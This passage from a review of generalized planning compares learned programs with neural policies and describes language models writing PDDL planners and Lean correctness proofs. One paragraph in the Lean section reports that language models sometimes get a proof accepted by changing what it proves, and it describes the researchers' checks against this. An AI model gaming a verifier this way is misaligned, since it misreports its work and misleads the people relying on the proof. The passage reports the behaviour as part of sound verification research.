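These results suggest that programs are more dependable on difficult levels, but comparing worst results favours them. The search selected programs by their worst result, apparently on the same levels, while PPO maximises average reward. In MouseCats, the network's average is about five times its worst result. Gumin and colleagues don't report averages for the programs, so it is unclear whether programs or networks do better on a typical level.

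The language helped in some games and hurt in others. In Dodgeball, an agent earns nothing until it has picked up a ball, thrown it and hit a moving target, which a network taking random actions is unlikely to do. Programs can refer to the ball and the target directly, so even short ones often interact with them. In ButtonCats, both kinds of policy learned to circle a button and press it repeatedly, but the language prevents programs from pressing it as often as the networks do. When Gumin and colleagues put the scores on a common scale, the networks had a higher average across all 14 games, mainly because of ButtonCats and Chase.

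Readers can also use their programs to see where transfer will fail. The Pathfinding program heads for the goal if the way looks clear. Otherwise, it picks a direction that combines a long unobstructed path with progress towards the goal. It can escape from narrow dead ends, but it has no memory or map, so a reader can predict that it might get stuck in a wide one, where the most promising direction does not lead out. Gumin and colleagues identify the same weakness.

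*Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) came closer to a matched comparison. In job-shop scheduling, each job consists of operations that must run on particular machines in a set order, and the aim is to finish all the jobs as early as possible. The paper's programs and its PPO network both use the same five summary measures of the situation to choose among five familiar rules, such as "do the shortest operation first". A typical program uses two weighted sums of these measures to choose among three of the rules.

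For problems with 100 jobs and 20 machines, the programs' schedules were on average 1.02% longer than the best known ones, and the network's were 7.06% longer. With a hundredth of the training, the programs still reached 4.19%. Neither the inputs nor the available choices can explain the gap between the programs and the network. Hu and colleagues suggest that PPO struggles to judge individual decisions because the reward arrives only at the end of a schedule, whereas their search compares complete results. The advantage may therefore come more from the search method than from the form of the policy. The experiment also doesn't show how well either transfers, because they trained a new program and a new network for every instance.

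*EliteTable* (2026) introduces another system for improving control programs, but there is no matched comparison between this system and networks, and the paper says that such comparisons are still needed. In classical planning, *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies* (2026) presents neural policies that are competitive with LAMA on difficult competition problems, which adds to the evidence that networks can transfer well.

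### Better transfer from larger policies

Extracting rules from a network changes how the policy is learned as well as its length. The extracted policy is trained from scratch on fixed answers instead of a changing reward signal, and its training examples may differ from the network's. Any of these differences could improve transfer, even without compression.

Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, tested distillation without shortening the policy. They distilled a trained policy into several new networks and averaged the networks' outputs. The resulting *ensemble* is larger than any of its members and no easier to read.

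In one task, a robot arm has to reach a target. The training versions place the arm's shoulder at four points on a circle around the target, 90° apart, while the test versions can place it anywhere on the circle. All the ensembles earned 1.17 in training, but their test results differed:

| Networks in the ensemble | Average return in tests |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.98 |

Varied training data helped even more. A single network scored 0.39 in the tests when trained on two shoulder positions, 0.78 when trained on four and 1.11 when trained on eight. One network trained on eight positions did better than 100 networks trained on four.

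Weltevrede and colleagues also proved a bound that contains both effects. If J\* is the best achievable return in the tests and J is the ensemble's return, then with high probability

J\* − J ≤ K · (κC₁ + C₂/√N).

N is the number of networks, and κ measures how far a test situation can be from the nearest training situation. With four shoulder positions, a test position is at most 45° from a training position, and with eight it is at most 22.5°. K, C₁ and C₂ depend on the task, the data and the networks. Using 100 networks instead of one makes the second term ten times smaller but leaves the first unchanged. The proof assumes infinitely wide networks, a teacher that is optimal in training, and a symmetry such as rotation that links the training and test situations.

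Distillation had similar benefits in a version of Four Rooms that meets few of these assumptions. The teacher scored 0.92 in training and 0.74 in tests. An ensemble of ten networks, distilled from the teacher's behaviour in a wider range of starting states, did significantly better than the teacher in the tests. Collecting the extra examples took about 12% as many steps as training the teacher.

A larger policy can therefore transfer better than a smaller one. Similarly, nine rule lists voting together did better than one in Yoon and colleagues' planning experiments. Weltevrede and colleagues didn't test short rules, so their results don't show that compression is useless. But if a tree transfers better than the network it came from, its brevity may not be the reason. To find out, researchers could distil the same teacher, with the same inputs and examples, into a short tree, a full-length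 tree and a new network, and test all three on new instances.

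## Can language models write general plans, and can the plans be proved correct?

The learners described so far build rules from conditions or features in a fixed language, and they fail when that language can't express what a domain requires. A language model can instead read the description of a domain and write a program for it in Python. Silver, Dan and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Planning in PDDL Domains with Pretrained Large Language Models*, did this with GPT-4. PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is the standard notation for domains and instances. Their procedure has four steps:

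1. Show the model the domain and two small instances, and ask for a short summary.
2. Tell the model that a simple strategy solves every problem in the domain without search, and ask what it is.
3. Ask for a Python function that takes the objects, initial state and goal of an instance and returns a plan.
4. Run the function on the training instances. If it fails, send the model an error report and ask for a correction, up to four times.

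The report may contain a crash message, the point the program had reached when its 30 seconds ran out, or an action written in the wrong form. If the plan is well formed but wrong, the plan checker VAL reports the precondition that doesn't hold.

The table shows the share of larger test instances solved, averaged over ten runs. PG3 is the rule learner that Yang and colleagues developed.

| Domain | GPT-4 | No error reports | No meaningful names | PG3 |
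|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 100% | 62% | 11% | 100% |
| Delivery | 90% | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Gripper | 90% | 50% | 10% | 100% |
| Ferry | 80% | 26% | 0% | 100% |
| Heavy | 60% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Spanner | 10% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Miconic | 1% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In Heavy, the agent stacks items in a box and may only put an item on a heavier one. It must start with the heaviest item, but the domain only specifies which of any two items is heavier. PG3's decision lists can't express "heavier than all the others", while a Python program can find the heaviest item with a loop.

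Programs that solved all the training instances nearly always solved all the test instances, so overfitting was rare. Most failures began with a flawed strategy. In Spanner, GPT-4's strategies often relied on the agent being able to walk back along the corridor. The corridor is one-way, but only the list of links in each instance shows this.

### Repairing the strategy before the program

GPT-4 tended to respond to error reports with small local corrections, which can't fix a program built on the wrong strategy. Stein, Hodel and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection*, therefore test the strategy first. The model writes the strategy as pseudocode, an outline halfway between ordinary language and a program, then follows it to write plans for six small instances, which VAL checks. If a plan fails, the model must identify the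 faulty step and explain what is wrong with it before revising the pseudocode.

In Logistics, for example, one outline omitted unloading a package from its truck before loading it onto a plane. The check caught the omission because the model's plan left out the same step. The check is indirect, since the model can make a mistake while following a correct strategy or silently fill a gap in an incomplete one.

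The model then turns the best pseudocode into Python and debugs the program in the same way. If the program still fails, the model starts again from the same strategy, but with the example's objects and goals in a different order.

With DeepSeek-V3.2, this method solved 82% of test instances on average across 17 domains, compared with 56% for Silver and colleagues' original procedure. In 14 domains, the best of three runs solved every test instance. Picking the best run by its test results favours the method, but Stein and colleagues also analysed these programs by hand and concluded that each solves every instance its domain's generator can produce. For Ferry, this means any number of cars and locations, provided that no car starts on the ferry and the goal doesn't specify the ferry's location.

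A conventional planner solved more instances overall, finishing 98% within 30 minutes. On the instances that both solved, the programs were faster 97% of the time, but their plans were about 10% longer. Generating the programs for all 17 domains cost about $5.50.

### Valid plans and short plans

A program that writes a whole plan at once can produce an invalid one. Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, avoid this by asking for a program that chooses one action at a time from a list of the available actions. If the program crashes or names an unavailable action, the surrounding code picks an available one at random. Any plan that reaches the goal is therefore valid, a property called *soundness*. But the program may run forever without reaching the goal.

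These policies solved 563 of 900 competition problems, slightly more than LAMA's 557. They solved all 90 problems in each of six domains but none in Sokoban or Floortile. Some of their plans for Transport were about 100 times as long as LAMA's, partly because the policies sometimes chose random actions that undid earlier ones.

*GenePlan* (Murray, Dervovic and colleagues, 2026) searches for programs that produce short plans. It keeps a population of ten programs and scores each by the average length of its plans on the training instances, with a large penalty for failures. It shows GPT-4o a few of the better programs with their scores and asks for a new program that combines and changes them. Each of the ten generations adds ten new programs, and GenePlan then keeps the best ten of the old and new combined.

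The GenePlan evaluation scores each plan by dividing the length of the shortest plan any method found by the length of the plan being scored. Unsolved problems score 0. GenePlan averaged 0.91 over eight domains, compared with 0.93 for the planner LAMA with 30 minutes per problem and 0.64 for a version of Silver and colleagues' approach that used the same language model as GenePlan. Almost half of GenePlan's gain over that version comes from the Miconic domain, where that version solved no problems.

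A GenePlan program cost $1.82 and took about 11 minutes to produce on average, then solved each problem in about half a second. This becomes faster overall than running LAMA on every problem after two problems in the domain where LAMA is slowest, and after 355 in the domain where it is fastest. In Sokoban, which has no known simple strategy, GenePlan produced a search algorithm that did not solve any of the problems.

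### Checking a property on the training instances

A checker can show the model where its program broke a stated requirement, instead of reporting only that the program failed. In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) ask the model for a program that estimates the distance to the goal. The requirement is that an agent that always moves to a state with a lower estimate never gets stuck. If the agent does get stuck, the model receives the state where this happened and its neighbours, with their estimates, and revises the program.

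This took 3.4 programs per domain on average. The final programs solved 623 of 900 test problems without search, and the agent got stuck in only one of 2,700 test runs. However, about 830 runs timed out, so we can't tell whether the agent would have got stuck later. Pereira and colleagues checked the requirement only on training problems and suggest proving it for whole domains as future work.

Part of such a proof can be automated when the rules are readable. In *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space*, Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues (2026) have a language model write rules over features, much like Bonet and Geffner's. The rules can also store an object for later use, such as the next car to move. A symbolic test certifies that the rules halt on every instance. For Spanner, one feature is the number of loose nuts plus the number of locations the man can still reach.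 This sum falls as he walks on and tightens nuts.

One new type of rule marks a choice that may need backtracking, such as which box to push in Sokoban. A search tries the alternatives for each such choice, while the other rules must work whichever permitted move the agent takes. With these rules, the search solved 1,709 of 1,890 test problems, more than the planner LAMA did.

Drexler and colleagues also prove that rules passing their halting test can take only polynomially many steps in the number of objects. Such rules therefore cannot solve the Towers of Hanoi, which requires exponentially many moves. The test proves only that the rules halt. Drexler and colleagues verified that the rules reach the goal on the training problems, but not on every instance.

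### Proving the Spanner program

Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, prove that a program reaches the goal in every instance of a specified class. They use Lean, a programming language in which people can also state and prove theorems about programs. Lean's *kernel*, a small trusted component, checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the language model that wrote it.

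Their example from Spanner has a corridor that runs from a shed through locations 1 and 2 to a gate. Bob starts in the shed, spanner 2 is at location 1, spanner 1 is at location 2, and two loose nuts are at the gate. The strategy is to walk to the gate, pick up every spanner on the way, and then tighten each nut with a different one, since each spanner works only once. The program follows it with two loops:

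- At each location, pick up every usable spanner. If a link leads onward, follow it and repeat.
- When no link leads onward, go through the loose nuts and tighten each with a usable spanner that Bob is carrying.

For this instance, it returns a plan of seven actions:

1. Walk to location 1.
2. Pick up spanner 2.
3. Walk to location 2.
4. Pick up spanner 1.
5. Walk to the gate.
6. Tighten nut 1 with spanner 1.
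7. Tighten nut 2 with spanner 2.

Stein and colleagues need the domain in Lean before they can state a theorem about this program. A conventional converter, which uses no language model, translates the domain from PDDL. It represents objects as numbers and each kind of fact as a function that returns true or false, such as one that checks whether a given object is at a given location. Each action becomes two functions, one that tests its preconditions and one that computes the next state.

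People then write the constraints that define a valid instance. For Spanner, these include the following:

- The links never lead back to a location already visited.
- There are at least as many spanners as nuts.
- All the nuts start loose.
- The goal requires every nut to be tight.

The theorem has the same form in every domain. For every initial state s and goal g,

ValidInit(s) and ValidGoal(s, g) ⇒ ValidPlan(solve(s, g), s) and SatisfiesGoal(runPlan(solve(s, g), s), g).

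Here `solve` is the program the model wrote, and `runPlan` computes the state at the end of that program's plan. The theorem needs both conclusions because `runPlan` applies an action even if its preconditions don't hold. Without the first conclusion, a program could tighten the nuts without leaving the shed and still appear to succeed.

A proof for Spanner has to justify the strategy's assumptions that the walk ends at the gate and that Bob arrives there with at least as many usable spanners as there are loose nuts. Each tightening then uses up one spanner and one loose nut, so he has enough spanners to tighten them all. The theorem gives the same guarantee for a program as showing that a policy is closed, safe and acyclic gives for a set of rules.

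The language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, first tried to write each proof in one piece, using Lean's error messages to correct it. This worked in seven domains. In the other six, the model replied that the proof was too complex to write that way. Stein and colleagues then asked for an outline of smaller statements, which the model proved and repaired one at a time. This produced five more proofs, including the one for Spanner, which took 46 definitions and intermediate results, 36 exchanges and about 46 minutes.

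Language models sometimes get Lean to accept a proof by changing what it proves. Stein and colleagues therefore reject code that redefines notation, require the theorem to appear exactly as they stated it, and allow no assumptions beyond Lean's standard ones. They then rebuild all the code from scratch and run a separate checker on it.

The 12 proved domains include Logistics, Satellite and Rovers, where Bonet and Geffner's GENEX method found no policy for the full domain. The exception was Transport, a delivery domain, where the model wrote a program that solved all the easy and medium competition problems but could not complete the proof. The procedure stops after six failed attempts in a row to repair the same statement. The program may still be correct, since nobody found an instance on which it fails.

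The count of 12 out of 13 measures the model's ability to write programs and proofs more than its ability to invent strategies. Stein and colleagues started with the pseudocode from the earlier project, which they checked and revised where necessary. They also left out four of that project's 17 domains. One was nearly a duplicate, and language models struggle to find a general plan for Beluga. For Minigrid and Visitall, it was hard to specify which instances are solvable.

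### What the constraints decide

PDDL cannot specify which instances a general plan should solve. As *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025) points out, Spanner's domain description allows any pattern of links, and the one-way corridor exists only in the instances. Stein and colleagues wrote their constraints by studying instance generators, example problems and descriptions of the domains.

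The Spanner program depends heavily on these constraints. It follows the first onward link it finds, so it could take the wrong branch at a fork. It tightens nuts without checking that they are at the gate, and it never uses the goal. If there were two nuts but only one spanner, and the goal was to tighten nut 2, the program would use the spanner on nut 1, even though the instance is solvable. The theorem still holds because the constraints exclude this instance.

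A mistake in the constraints on valid instances can make a correct proof less useful than it appears. If the constraints are too narrow, the proof covers fewer instances than the user wants. If they contradict each other, no instance is valid, and the theorem is true of any program, even one that always returns an empty plan. Checking that some real instances satisfy the constraints would rule out a contradiction, but the constraints could still be too narrow. Constraints that are too broad are easier to notice, because no proof can exist if they admit an unsolvable instance.

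Stein and colleagues also supply *invariants*, facts that should remain true throughout a plan, such as that every nut is either loose or tight. The model has to prove that each action preserves them. This check catches an invariant that an action can break, but not one that wrongly excludes some initial states.

The link between PDDL and Lean depends on the converter, which Stein and colleagues justify on paper instead of proving correct in Lean. The theorem also doesn't limit the plan's length or the program's running time, and it can't show that the domain description matches a real workshop.

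### Have the models seen these domains before?

Most of these domains are old benchmarks, so the models' training data probably includes descriptions of them and perhaps solutions. Silver and colleagues thought GPT-4 had probably seen at least four of their domains, though not general plans for them. They created Heavy for their study, so the 60% success rate on it can't come from memory. Murray and colleagues also created new domains, one about research projects and one about trading. GenePlan solved every test problem in both, although its plans for the research domain were noticeably longer than LAMA's.

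Another test is to rename everything in a familiar domain. In their earlier work, Stein and colleagues gave seven domains new but meaningful names, so that Ferry, for example, became a domain in which a squirrel carries nuts from tree to tree. They also made versions with labels such as "action_1". The table shows the share of problems solved with GPT-4o, averaged over three runs.

| Domain | Original names | New meaningful names | Meaningless labels |
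|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| Heavy | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Hiking | 33% | 100% | 67% |
| Spanner | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| All seven domains | 76% | 76% | 35% |

The unchanged average with meaningful names suggests that the model wasn't simply recalling programs for familiar domains. Spanner may be an exception, though three runs are too few to be sure. The results with meaningless labels are harder to interpret, because these labels remove helpful clues as well as familiar words. Heavy was new to GPT-4 in 2023, and the model's success rate on it still fell to zero without meaningful names.

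The effect of names also depends on the model and method. GenePlan solved no problems in any of its eight domains without them. But Chen and colleagues, who used newer models and picked the best of many programs, still solved every problem in Ferry, Miconic and Spanner without names.

Renaming doesn't guarantee that a domain is unfamiliar either. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, replaced all the names in eight domains with random strings and asked models for plans rather than programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning showed that it consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure alone. It never recognised Spanner, Miconic, Rovers or Childsnack, yet renaming only reduced the number of problems it solved in these four from 141 to 134. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities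 In LLM Planners* (2026) similarly found that models can often translate a disguised domain back into its ordinary meaning.

The 12 proofs are valid wherever the strategies came from, because prior exposure can't make an incorrect Lean proof pass the kernel. But prior exposure could make success in these domains a poor guide to success elsewhere. All 12 domains were public by the time of the experiment, and the model received a checked strategy for each. The experiment therefore did not test how often the whole process would succeed in an unfamiliar domain, starting from the description alone.

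### A program without a teacher

These programs come from a description of the domain, not from an existing agent's behaviour, so we can't assume they explain how an agent acts. Suppose a neural network controls a robot in Spanner and picks up only as many spanners as there are nuts, while the proved program picks up every spanner. Both reach the goal, but an engineer who used the program to predict the network's behaviour would wrongly expect the robot to pick up every spanner.

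As with the drones' decision trees, the proof applies to the program, not the network. Engineers who ran the program instead would have to start it in a state that satisfies the constraints. The Spanner proof assumes that all the nuts are loose at the start, so it doesn't cover a program that takes over from the network after the first nut has been tightened.
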